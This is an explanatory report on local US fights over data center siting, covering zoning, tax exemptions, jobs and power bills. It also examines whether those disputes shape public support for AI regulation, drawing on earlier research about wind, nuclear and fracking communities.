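# How local data center politics shapes public attitudes toward AI regulation

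## What communities decide about data centers, and what counts as AI regulation

A data center is a building or campus of computers that stores data and runs software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since about 2023, residents of nearly every American state have fought over whether technology companies may build more of them nearby, on what terms and at whose expense. They argue mostly about land, noise, water, taxes and electricity bills. AI regulation, meaning rules on how companies develop, test, sell or use AI systems, is a separate subject that different officials mostly handle. But demand for AI drives much of the construction, so a zoning hearing may be a resident's first chance to support or oppose something an AI company wants. It is unclear whether that experience changes what people want from AI law.

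### Data centers and AI campuses

Data centers existed before the AI boom, and email, online shopping and banking run on them. AI has changed their number and size. Mural, who studies data centers and energy at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote in *Harvard scholar* (2026) that more than 1,000 proposals were pending in the United States and attributed the wave to demand for AI.

A data center's size is usually measured by how much electricity it can draw at one moment, in megawatts (MW). Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists two Virginia proposals from 2024 that differ widely in size: a 50 MW DC Blox site of up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond, and a 300 MW Province Group site of about 1.5 million square feet in Powhatan County. The industry calls the biggest sites hyperscale. They draw tens to thousands of megawatts and are usually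 for one of the largest technology companies. A 100 MW facility, modest by current standards, can use as much electricity as 90,000 homes, according to Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*. At the same ratio, the 1,200 MW planned for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is equivalent to about a million homes.

AI increases data centers' electricity use because the chips that train and run large models need far more power than ordinary servers. Training, in which a company builds a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips, doesn't have to happen near customers, so companies can build on rural land that older data center operators might have passed over.

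No physical feature cleanly separates AI data centers from others. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, counted a project as AI-driven if its announced load reached 100 MW or if the developer described it as serving AI. That convention is sensible for research but not much help to residents. A resident reading an application for a 60 MW building with an unnamed tenant cannot tell whether the computers will train models or store photographs.

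### Who decides what

Siting is the decision about where a facility goes and under what conditions. Local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a White House that favors construction has limited control over delays, as Data Center Watch notes. In a city or town, the council usually decides. Outside city limits, the decision belongs to the county board or, in states such as Michigan, often the township. A planning or zoning commission first studies the application and makes a recommendation, which the elected body may ignore. In Fort Worth, Texas, the Zoning Commission voted narrowly against the $750 million Rock Creek campus in July 2024, and the City Council approved the zoning two months later.

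The main local tool is the zoning ordinance, which divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Where data centers are listed, a developer may need little more than approval of a site plan. Otherwise it needs a rezoning, which requires a public hearing and a vote. DC Blox withdrew its plan near Richmond in November 2024 after county staff and residents raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a smaller building on a part of the property that required no rezoning. Clark and Halsey report that Goochland County, also in Virginia, created a special technology zone to prevent approval fights. Some places with no rules for data centers adopted a moratorium, a temporary stop on approving or building them, while officials wrote the rules. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium, partly to see how a neighboring project turned out.

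Local bodies can also restrict data centers by refusing them utility service. In April 2026, the utilities authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year. As Mural describes, this blocked projects including one by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Towns and counties hold these powers because states grant them, and states can take them back. Preemption means a higher level of government overriding the laws of a lower one. West Virginia cut local zoning power over data centers in 2025, while a similar bill failed in New Hampshire in May 2026. Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it. State legislatures also exempt data centers from sales or use tax on equipment and sometimes on electricity, and several have debated their own moratoriums.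 State utility commissions, which are separate regulators, approve the rates electric companies charge.

Congress does not vote on county zoning, but the federal government influences data center construction through taxes, energy law and federal land. The Navy, for example, has invited companies to bid for data center sites on its bases. The Trump administration has made data center construction a strategic priority.

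Judges can overrule any of these bodies. Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned land for the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion project of the companies QTS and Compass, and nearby residents and a battlefield preservation group sued. A state appeals court upheld a ruling against the rezoning in March 2026 and the companies gave up, according to the University of Florida. Developers sue as well. Mural lists Saline Township, Michigan, among the places facing a developer's suit over a zoning decision, and Fortune (2026) reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline began weeks after residents voted against it. Local rejection therefore has real but uncertain power, and a host community, the place where a data center stands or is planned, may vote against a project and still see it built.

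### The path of a typical proposal

A developer typically starts by finding a few hundred acres near transmission lines and signing a contract to buy them. It often signs through a company set up for the purpose, so that neither neighbors nor rival sellers know who the buyer is. It may also ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it shares details. In Culpeper County, Virginia, a firm called Culpeper Acquisitions proposed a $12 billion plan for 426 acres, and press reports could only suggest that Google or Meta might be the eventual user.

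Gutierrez studied seven cancelled or stalled projects through nearly 500 documents, including council minutes, campaign material and press reports. Opponents built their case around early secrecy, such as non-disclosure agreements, hidden end users and closed-door negotiations, more consistently than around any other concern. The seven cases are not a representative sample and include no fights that opponents lost. Carbon Direct, the climate firm behind the study, also advises developers to engage communities early, an approach the findings favor. The complaint about secrecy concerns how projects are handled and would apply equally to a warehouse.

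The proposal becomes public when the developer files for rezoning. Neighbors get notice, the planning commission holds a hearing, and the elected board votes. Many projects end during this process. In July 2024, Headwaters Site Development withdrew its request to rezone 67 acres in Fauquier County, Virginia, before the planning commission had heard the case.

Alongside the rezoning, the developer negotiates a tax deal. A local government may offer an abatement, a cut in property tax for a set number of years, in return for promises about investment or roads. The state tax exemption is separate and usually needs no local vote. A local government can reopen a project after approving it. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023, with a tax abatement and a performance agreement. A newly elected board then voted to renegotiate, and by April 2024 it was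 considering returning more than 500 acres to agricultural zoning.

The developer next has to secure power. The utility works out what lines and substations the site needs, and the two sign a contract. In some states, the contract falls under a large-load tariff, an electricity rate meant to make very large customers pay for the grid they need. Clark and Halsey argue that this step constrains the biggest operators more than local approval does. It can also renew local opposition. After the county board in Fairfax County, Virginia, gave initial approval to a project in the Bren Mar district in September 2024, opponents shifted their focus to the substation and transmission lines it would need near their homes.

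The site plan and the remaining permits, for matters such as drainage, water and backup generators, come last. After the Fort Worth developer got its zoning, it still had to submit a site plan and show that it complied with the city's water rules. By this stage, little of the basic bargain is still negotiable. Gutierrez argues that a project's political path is largely set before formal permitting begins, so residents often join the debate after the important conversations have taken place.

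### How opposition grew, and how researchers count it

The most quoted measure of local opposition to data centers is the number of projects it has blocked or delayed. The best-known count comes from Data Center Watch, which the AI security firm 10a Labs runs. Egan's *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (2026) reports yearly figures from its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, of one project in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 48 in 2025 (31 cancellations and 17 delays). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* recorded at least 75 in three months, worth about $130 billion. The count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), although by then there were 843 opposition groups in 49 states. Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reported that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in November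 2026.

Data Center Watch counts blocked and delayed projects using local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It classes a project as blocked if authorities denied a permit or the developer withdrew in response to opposition, and as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still pursuing the project. The group warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, since power supply, incentives and the market also cause projects to fail.

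Its dollar totals deserve more caution than its project counts. The first report valued blocked projects at $18 billion, but $14 billion of that was a single plan by the developer Tract in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the Buckeye area in August. Construction Dive also reported that the number of planned data centers in one database rose by 203% between March and August 2026. The number of blocked projects could therefore rise even if communities were no more hostile than before.

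Other counts are narrower. The publication Heatmap, whose figures appear in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), includes only cancellations due to local opposition and found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) divides the 16 into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers. These series differ in level and should not be combined. All of them show a steep rise after 2024, but none measures public opinion of AI.

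### Three kinds of rule

"Regulating data centers" and "regulating AI" sound close enough that polls and politicians run them together. At least three different things are in play.

Local rules for data centers govern where they can be built, how tall and loud they can be, and how much water they can use. Peculiar, Missouri, took a blunter approach in October 2024, when it removed data centers from its zoning ordinance, ending a $1.5 billion proposal.

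Some rules, including changes to tax exemptions, determine how much of the cost the data center company pays. For example, Ohio's utility commission ordered in July 2025 that large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The commission wanted to keep other customers from paying for lines built to serve a data center that never needs them.

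Rules on AI systems apply to the technology wherever the computers are. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. From here on, "AI regulation" refers only to this third kind of rule.

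Local data center rules and AI laws address different problems. Peculiar's ordinance does not affect how a company trains a model in Abilene or whether people in Peculiar can use it. California's act does not lower electric bills or reduce noise from cooling fans. A farmer can fight a rezoning over noise without caring how companies test chatbots, and an electrician can want both the construction job and a strict AI law.

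Protesters and legislators still link data centers with AI more broadly. A photograph caption in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October 2026 protest against both artificial intelligence and data centers in New York's City Hall Park, ahead of a City Council committee hearing. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would restrict construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A poll respondent who supports that bill might want fewer data centers, safer AI or both, and a researcher could not tell which from that response alone.

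### Four possible answers

A spillover is a shift in someone's view of AI regulation caused by a local data center dispute. The shift could go in either direction. Residents who have watched officials sign non-disclosure agreements may decide that AI companies in general need oversight. Others might come to oppose regulation, perhaps because a data center funds their schools and new AI rules seem to threaten the company that owns it. It is also possible that the dispute doesn't change people's views of AI because they see the data center as a land-use issue, like a quarry or a chicken plant.

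The fourth possibility is reverse causation, in which people oppose data centers because they already dislike AI. Some evidence is compatible with this. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to an advisory firm's report covered by Fortune (2026), so most opponents cannot be reacting to living near one. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all Americans live near a data center, and it does not show what the other 92% object to. In a national survey of registered voters, Clark and Halsey found that people who used AI chatbots more were more willing to accept a data center in their area.

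Spillover and reverse causation look the same in a single survey, because both predict that people who oppose the local data center will also tend to want stricter AI rules. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence of which opinion came first, or a comparison of otherwise similar people whose towns did and did not get a data center.

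## Why hosting a data center might change views of AI: theory and earlier infrastructure

Researchers have only begun to study public opinion about data centers, and *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about them, describes the existing work as limited. Researchers have surveyed people living near nuclear plants, gas wells and wind farms for decades, and these projects also bring outside companies, local burdens and disputed benefits. Most of that research covers views of a facility or an energy source, and very little covers support for regulation. It can therefore show which kinds of opinion change are plausible, but not how views of AI will actually change.

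### Five mechanisms

Material self-interest is the simplest mechanism. People who expect higher bills, noise or pressure on the water supply ask officials to limit noise, set a large-load tariff or block the data center. A dispute over those harms gives residents no new reason to support or oppose AI laws, which do not address them.

Residents who depend economically on a data center, through its taxes or wages, may resist AI rules that they think would hurt its owner. This effect should take time to appear, because a proposed data center pays hardly anyone except the person selling the land.

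Generalization means applying a lesson from one case to a wider class, as when secrecy about one project leads a resident to distrust AI companies in general. This is the most direct way a zoning dispute can lead to support for AI regulation.

Under reverse causation, people oppose a data center because they already dislike AI, so they would want stricter AI rules even if no developer had come to their county.

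Cues are signals from politicians, parties and campaign groups about which position to take. Few people have a settled opinion on how companies should test AI models, so many may adopt the position of a leader they trust. Cues can increase or reduce support for regulation, since one politician may present data centers and unregulated AI as a single problem while another presents both as sources of jobs.

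| Mechanism | Predicted support for AI regulation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Material self-interest | No change | Residents want stricter siting and electricity rules, but their views of AI law match those of similar people elsewhere |
| Economic dependence | Lower | Support falls after a data center opens, most where it pays the most tax or wages |
| Generalization | Higher | Support rises after a dispute, most among people who took part in it |
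| Reverse causation | Already higher among opponents; the dispute changes nothing | Dislike of AI comes before the project and predicts opposition both near and far away |
| Cues | Higher or lower, depending on the leaders | Views shift by party after leaders take sides, including in places with no project |

Several mechanisms can operate in the same town. Dependence and generalization could cancel out, so average opinion would stay the same even though many people had changed their minds.

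### Self-interest and the Ontario wind vote

De Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2019) note in *Concentrated Burdens* that political scientists have mostly treated self-interest as a minor influence on policy opinions. The usual exception is a policy whose personal stakes are large and easy to see. Most people cannot work out what a change to the tax code would cost them, but they know whether a new road would pass their house. In *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, Weeden and Kurzban (2017) dispute the view that self-interest usually matters little, and point out that *The American Voter*, a classic study of opinion in the 1950s, gave it a key role in views of social welfare.

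The stakes are clear, for example, when a facility would be close to home. In an experiment on opioid addiction clinics, de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson varied the distance between the clinic and the respondent's home, and people across the political spectrum were less supportive when it was closer. Lower-income Republicans also had a financial interest that conflicted with their party's usual position, which narrowed the partisan gap in support by more than half.

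The strongest evidence that local costs change political behavior comes from wind farms in Ontario, Canada. In 2009, the province's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered long-term contracts for renewable power and took away local governments' authority to block projects. Developers then built where the wind was strong and landowners were willing. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning that turbines were placed almost as if a researcher had assigned them at random. Since communities could neither refuse turbines nor easily attract them, their politics should not have determined which ones got them.

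Stokes compared 6,186 voting precincts, with about 350 voters each, in the provincial elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. The main model was, in words:

Liberal vote share = constant + precinct effect + election effect + (α × turbine) + error

The precinct effect accounts for whatever is permanent about a place, such as a long conservative tradition, and the election effect for swings that happened everywhere that year. "Turbine" equals 1 if the precinct had a turbine (or, in a separate version, a proposal for one) and 0 otherwise. α is the extra change in precincts with turbines. It measures the turbines' effect only if both groups of precincts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the earlier trends make plausible.

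The provincial Liberals lost 4 to 5 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 8 to 10 points in those with a working one. The losses faded out beyond about 3 km. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines and found a loss of about 8 points within 3 km. The federal Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, lost only 1 to 2 points near turbines, roughly a quarter of the provincial party's losses.

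That pattern fits self-interest well. Neighbors reacted to a burden they could see and mostly blamed only the government responsible for it, though the small federal loss may be a sign of generalization. Cues were also present, because every district with a turbine had at least one anti-wind group by 2011 and both rival parties had promised to end the program, so it is hard to know how many votes would have shifted without them. Supporters of wind power have not always lost votes near wind farms. In the United States, Democratic candidates have tended to gain votes where developers built turbines.

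The Ontario study shows that a local dispute can change policy while most people's opinions stay the same. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, yet the government froze the program in 2012. Stokes estimates that the government had lost about 6,050 votes over turbines in the preceding election, perhaps too few to decide a single seat. Because the study measured votes, it does not show whether angry neighbors changed their minds about climate change.

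### Economic dependence near reactors and gas wells

Nuclear plants are the standard example of an industry that communities grow attached to. The American Nuclear Society's *Public support for nuclear energy is highest among plant neighbors* (2022) reports on a survey of 910 people living within 10 miles of a working American plant. Of these, 91% had a favorable impression of the plant, 88% had a positive opinion of nuclear energy and 78% would support another reactor on the site. *Public perspectives on the design of fusion energy facilities* (2025) describes host communities that came to see a plant as part of their identity and regretted its closure. Some host communities have also considered accepting nuclear waste.

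The nuclear industry's trade group sponsored the American survey, and the results could have other explanations. People who fear reactors can avoid moving near one, and many plant workers live close by. More important, people can like an industry without wanting it less regulated. Someone may feel comfortable living near a reactor because federal inspectors visit it. The survey therefore supports the dependence argument's first claim, that hosts can come to like the industry, but not its second, that they then resist rules on it.

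Surveys in China suggest that people living near a nuclear plant do not always become attached to it. *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)* found that 68.6% of respondents near the Qinshan plant opposed building a plant locally, while 56.6% supported the use of nuclear power. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have held both views. *Radiation knowledge and anxiety levels among residents* found that 26% of residents around the Sanmen plant supported nuclear plant construction in 2021, 18% opposed it and 56% were neutral or unsure. Support was lower than the 32% recorded in a 2011 Sanmen survey, though many residents may have stopped thinking about the plant.

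Fracking distributes money less evenly than a nuclear plant does. Companies pay landowners for the right to drill and pump fluid underground, which cracks rock and releases oil or gas. Neighbors without a lease may receive nothing, yet still have to live with truck traffic and worry about their well water. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) cites research by Dokshin on local fracking bans in New York, which found that residents were more likely to win a ban where they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. Payments seem to protect an industry when enough local people receive them.

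Communities that host data centers resemble the New York towns with few leases more than they resemble communities that host nuclear plants. Miklian argues that the local gains in jobs and taxes are typically slim. The older "growth machine" theory of local politics holds that landowners, developers and allied officials profit from new construction while a wider population bears the burdens. If that is right, officials and landowners should become economically dependent on data centers well before ordinary residents do. For example, a county treasurer may worry that new AI rules will drive a company away even if nearby residents do not.

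### When distrust spreads beyond one site

German anti-nuclear protest is an example of generalization, since protesters moved on from particular plants to the question of who decided energy policy. In the early 1970s, the German, French and Swiss governments planned to line the upper Rhine with nuclear plants, refineries and chemical works. Hager's *A New Look at NIMBY* recounts how farmers, wine growers, students and clergy petitioned, sued, demonstrated and eventually occupied building sites. Local planning authorities complained that higher levels of government had consulted them late or not at all. The protesters founded an institute for scientists skeptical of nuclear power, and veterans of the protests later helped make the area a center of solar technology.

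American data center disputes share some of these features, including the complaints about secrecy that Gutierrez documented. *The Infrastructure Divide* cites related research on data-sharing projects, where backlash was more likely when communities felt poorly informed or learned too late that companies were involved.

But Hager chose the Rhine protests because they led to wider change. The book collects such cases without claiming that local protest always has this effect. It also describes activists, whereas most people who live near a disputed site never join a group or speak at a hearing, and their views may not change in the same way.

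The closest test among ordinary residents comes from wind and solar farms. In *Nonpartisans hold the key*, Zhou, Li and Prakash (2025) asked whether living near one was associated with different views of climate policy in general. They used Nationscape, a very large American survey from 2019 to 2021, and checked whether each respondent's zip code contained wind turbines or a solar farm. Respondents said whether they agreed with large-scale investment in technology to protect the environment, which the study scored as 1 for agreement, 0 for unsure and −1 for disagreement. The study compared people within the same county and adjusted for age, income, education and other traits.

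Having turbines nearby made essentially no difference among Democrats. Republicans near turbines scored 0.06 lower, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Independents scored 0.07 higher, mainly because fewer of them opposed the policy, but this difference had a standard error of 0.04 and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Solar farms had no detectable effect on any group. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Democrats and Republicans interpret a local project through what their parties have already told them, while Independents are freer to learn from experience.

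This is probably the most useful earlier result for the question of AI regulation, because it separates views of the facility from views of the wider policy. It suggests that living near a project alone changes few minds about national policy. The survey could not test the effect of a bitter dispute, because it could not distinguish zip codes where residents had fought the turbines from those where they had welcomed them.

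### Views that came first, and views that parties supply

Some of what looks like a reaction to a local project reflects views people already held. *Proximity, NIMBYism, and Public Support for Energy Infrastructure* (2020) surveyed 16,200 Americans about energy projects then in development and compared people living near them with people farther away. Distance was only weakly related to support. Concern about climate change, attitude to risk, perceptions of the local environment and trust in energy companies all mattered more, and many people form such views long before a developer arrives. The result on trust is ambiguous, though, because a badly handled project may itself have made people distrustful.

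Opposition to data centers can likewise arise without one nearby. Miklian counted 603 local restrictions on data centers in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them adopted that year, and reports that councils sometimes acted when no project was pending. Reverse causation or ordinary caution could explain this. Restrictions became more common in counties next to one that had already adopted them, which suggests that officials and residents also learn from nearby disputes.

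Places that fight a project differ systematically from other places that could host one. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) covers wind projects from 2000 to 2016. Opposition was more likely in areas with a larger share of White residents in the United States and in wealthier areas in Canada. If the same holds for data centers, towns that fought one may have differed from quieter towns in their views of AI before anyone filed an application. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would then mistake those earlier differences for effects of the dispute.

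Party cues seem to matter most to people far from a facility. *How geographic distance and political ideology interact to influence public perception* (Clarke, Bugden and colleagues, 2016) examines support for fracking using a 2013 telephone survey and the distance from each respondent's county to the nearest of the seven most productive shale areas. Conservatives were generally more supportive than liberals, and the gap was wider among people who lived farther away. The paper's favored explanation is construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in more abstract terms. On this account, someone 1,000 km from a gas field relies mostly on ideology because they can't see how it affects local traffic, wages and well water.

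Nearly half of the study's 1,000 respondents had no opinion on fracking, which left only 524 for the analysis. Among those with opinions, support depended on wording. It averaged 2.75 on a four-point scale when the interviewer said "shale oil or gas development" and 2.35 with "hydraulic fracturing or fracking." Opinions of AI rules may be at least as easy to change.

The fracking and wind studies measured opinions on different things, which may explain their different findings about party. Clarke and colleagues asked about fracking itself and found that party loyalties mattered less among people who lived nearby. When Zhou and colleagues asked about a broader policy, Democrats and Republicans near turbines held much the same views as members of their own party elsewhere. Local experience may therefore weaken the influence of party on views of a data center while leaving it strong on views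 of AI law.

### What is wrong with "not in my backyard"

People often explain siting disputes with the phrase "not in my backyard," or NIMBY. Strictly, a NIMBY supports a type of facility in general and opposes it only near home. American social scientists had adopted the term by the early 1980s, and many wrote about a NIMBY "syndrome," as if opposition were an illness. Applied to data centers, the label implies that opponents are happy to use AI but want the data centers built near someone else. If that were true of most opponents, siting disputes would have little to do with AI regulation.

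Researchers object to the NIMBY label partly because it fits few people. *Wind Power and NIMBYism in Norway* found that supporting wind power in general but opposing it near home was not very widespread among survey respondents. In the Qinshan survey, however, at least a quarter of respondents fit the description. The proportion evidently depends on the technology and the place, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

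Another objection is that people who use the label take the project's value for granted. They treat the developer as representing the public interest and residents as selfish. Hager notes that some disputed projects turned out to be unnecessary. After Minnesota residents stopped the state from building hazardous waste storage sites, for example, the state turned to preventing waste and never needed the sites. *Beyond NIMBYs and NOOMBYs*, which reviews wind farm research, adds that claims of overwhelming public support often rest on polls whose sponsors, samples and wording nobody has examined closely.

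People in these disputes also use the word "NIMBY" to attack the other side. *Using the Language of NIMBY*, which draws on a fight over a proposed road, recommends that researchers study how participants use the term and stop applying it to people. Most studies in this literature instead ask whether residents trust the company, whether they had a real say, what they think the project would do to the area and whether they want it built anywhere. The answers matter for the mechanisms in the table because an opponent who objects to noise has a different reason to care about AI law from one who objects to secret negotiations or to AI itself.

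Distance still matters if the label is dropped, since the opioid experiment and the Ontario vote both showed its effect. Stokes describes the Ontario result as evidence for the NIMBY hypothesis, but notes that some residents may oppose turbines anywhere or object to how the government chose the sites. Ontario had also taken away local control, and communities may be angrier about a turbine they cannot refuse than about one they have negotiated over.

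### Where the comparison fails

People who live near a nuclear reactor or a fracking well face much of the danger that regulation is meant to reduce, so they have a personal interest in rules on reactor safety or drilling. Living near a data center, by contrast, does not increase a person's risk of receiving a fraudulent chatbot message or losing a job to automation, which can happen in any county. Studies of nuclear and fracking communities could therefore overstate how readily a local dispute produces demand for AI regulation.

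Wind farms are a closer match, since the benefits of climate policy are spread across the world. But Ontario's climate policy put turbines near people's homes, so residents who opposed the turbines had a reason to oppose the policy. Because AI regulation does not put data centers anywhere, an angry neighbor has no such reason to oppose regulation, and may support it in the hope that it slows construction.

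People also have more direct experience of AI than of nuclear power. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a dam, so the plant may be a neighbor's only experience of the technology. Residents near a data center may use AI at work, see their children use it for homework and hear about it constantly in the news. These experiences shape their views of AI law, but people with no data center nearby have them too, so any effect of living near one would be in addition to these influences.

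Views of a data center may generalize more easily than views of a wind farm, because the company behind the data center may also make the chatbot on a resident's phone. Few people know the name of the company that owns a wind farm. Anger at a data center company as a landowner could easily extend to its role as an AI developer, but only if residents know who the company is, which early secrecy can prevent.

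## Tax breaks, jobs and power bills: what the public accounts show

Self-interest and economic dependence can change residents' opinions only if residents would notice the money they gain or lose because of data centers. State audits, tax records and utility studies show roughly how large those amounts are. Several states have given up much more sales tax through tax breaks than they forecast, while a few counties collect enough from data centers to hold down everyone else's taxes. The effect on electricity bills varies by region and is hard to separate from the effect of fuel costs.

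### How a tax exemption works

Businesses usually pay sales tax on the computers they buy. A data center exemption waives the tax for companies that promise a minimum investment and, in most states, a number of jobs. Virginia, whose northern counties form the world's largest data center market, has had one since 2010. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) lists servers, routers, chillers and backup generators among the exempt purchases, while ordinary building work remains taxable.

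The exemption also applies when a company upgrades or replaces its equipment, typically about every five years. A company that buys $1 billion of servers where the sales tax is 6% saves $60 million. If it replaces them at the same price after 5, 10 and 15 years, it saves $240 million in all, although the data center needs no more workers than when it opened. Replacements can also cost more than the original servers, because AI servers are far more expensive than ordinary ones. Texas also exempts electricity, so it gives up revenue every month that a data center runs.

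A legislature decides each year how much to spend on grants, but the cost of an uncapped tax exemption depends on how much companies buy. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) warned in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* that data center exemptions were endangering state budgets. They wrote the report for Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies and is generally critical of them.

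The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, rejects the word "subsidy" and argues that exempting business equipment is ordinary sales tax policy. Many economists would agree that a sales tax should fall on consumers and not on the tools businesses use. But a law firm in the same town as a data center generally pays sales tax on its computers, so the exemption favors one industry over others.

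### What states report losing

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $928 million in fiscal 2023 | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $14.6 million for the 2014–15 budget | $3.3 billion projected for the 2028–29 budget |
| Georgia | $327 million forecast for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion, a revised forecast for the same year |

The rows are not directly comparable because Texas budgets cover two years and the Texas figure includes only state tax, while Virginia's includes the local share of the sales tax.

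Georgia's forecasters made the largest recent error. They published their first estimate of the cost of the state's data center sales tax exemption in May 2025 and raised it by more than $2 billion eight months later, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). Legislators wrote the exemption before the AI boom, when data centers were smaller and companies built fewer of them.

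Texas made a similar mistake over a longer period. Warner and Thornton (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report that official analyses in 2013 and 2015 projected "no significant fiscal impact." The growth figures in the table come from the Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026). Even the latest projection is probably too low. In July 2026, the state's chief revenue estimator told senators that the next one would be "significantly higher" because the state expected to certify about ten more data centers a month (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

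Texas officials also know little about whether companies keep their promises. Of the 138 data centers in the program, the state had audited 20 and found that six had broken the terms. At least four of the six had not created the required jobs. Companies that break the terms must repay the tax. But companies can use the exemption from the first day and have five years to meet their targets, so the state has not yet checked most of them. The audited sites may not be typical, so the 30% breach rate might not hold for the rest.

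Georgia, Virginia and Texas each report losing at least $1 billion a year to data center tax breaks, according to a Good Jobs First study covered in News From The States' *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Another 14 states do not disclose their losses, so nobody can calculate a reliable national total.

### Whether Virginia gets its money back

Virginia has studied its exemption more closely than most states have. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research and audit office, reviewed it again in November 2026. The exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and the business activity it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes. The state therefore recovered 22 cents per dollar, excluding local taxes, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia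 data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

The companies' reported savings for fiscal 2023 to 2025 add up to about $4.2 billion. *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026) puts JLARC's total for all five years lower, at about $4.05 billion. JLARC may have counted only the state's share of the sales tax.

JLARC had earlier estimated the return at 48 cents, Cardinal News (2026) reported in June. The return may have fallen partly because equipment purchases grew faster than employment. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, exempt purchases rose 53%, while the companies' direct employment rose 18%. Still, the exemption did fairly well compared with Virginia's other incentives, producing more jobs per $1 million than any except grants in the earlier review.

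Whether the state lost the other 78 cents depends on what the companies would have done without the exemption. Cardinal News (2026) explained in January that the exemption is a giveaway if they would have come to Virginia anyway. If they would have gone elsewhere, Virginia gave up nothing, because there would have been no purchases to tax. In 2019, JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment would not have happened in Virginia without the exemption. On that assumption, for each dollar of exemption, Virginia gave up only 10 cents it would otherwise have collected and got 22 cents back. If only half the investment depended on the exemption, Virginia gave up 50 cents and got back less than 22.

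Adding local taxes makes the result more favorable. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.23 billion in waived sales tax. Let *b* be the share of investment that depended on the exemption. Without the exemption, the companies that still came would pay the ordinary taxes plus the sales tax, so governments would collect:

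(1 − *b*) × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion)

This is less than $5.35 billion whenever *b* is above about 38%. State and local governments together could therefore gain more than they lose even if the 90% estimate is much too high. The department, which counts the whole exemption as a cost, more cautiously estimated that without the exemption Virginia's governments would have lost nearly $1.3 billion over the period. Neither calculation includes the local tax breaks that some companies received or the cost of public services.

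The 90% estimate is hard to check. In JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), industry representatives unanimously said that ending the exemption would hurt the state's ability to attract and keep data centers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but most of the states competing with Virginia do offer similar exemptions, and a company choosing among them would notice if Virginia's ended. The estimate also applies only to one state acting alone, because companies would still have to build somewhere if every state repealed its exemption at once.

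### Jobs, and one deal worked through

A data center employs many people during construction and few afterward. According to JLARC, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its busiest. JLARC estimated that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs to Virginia's economy, but most of the benefit comes from construction. An electrician can work steadily for years if companies keep starting new buildings, but a county with a single site may see only one period of construction work.

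Virginia law prevents officials from publishing any one company's tax savings, so residents cannot work out the exact cost of a project from the state's report. Two Amazon sites in Georgia allow a rough estimate. Amazon is investing more than $11 billion in Butts and Douglas counties and expects to create at least 550 permanent jobs, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. In Virginia, exempt equipment made up 68% of data center investment in fiscal 2025. If the same share applies to Amazon's sites and the company claims the full exemption, the initial cost to the state is as follows.

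| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment | $11 billion |
| Exempt equipment, at 68% | $7.5 billion |
| State sales tax forgone, at Georgia's rate of 4% | $300 million |
| Permanent jobs | 550 |
| State tax forgone per permanent job | About $545,000 |

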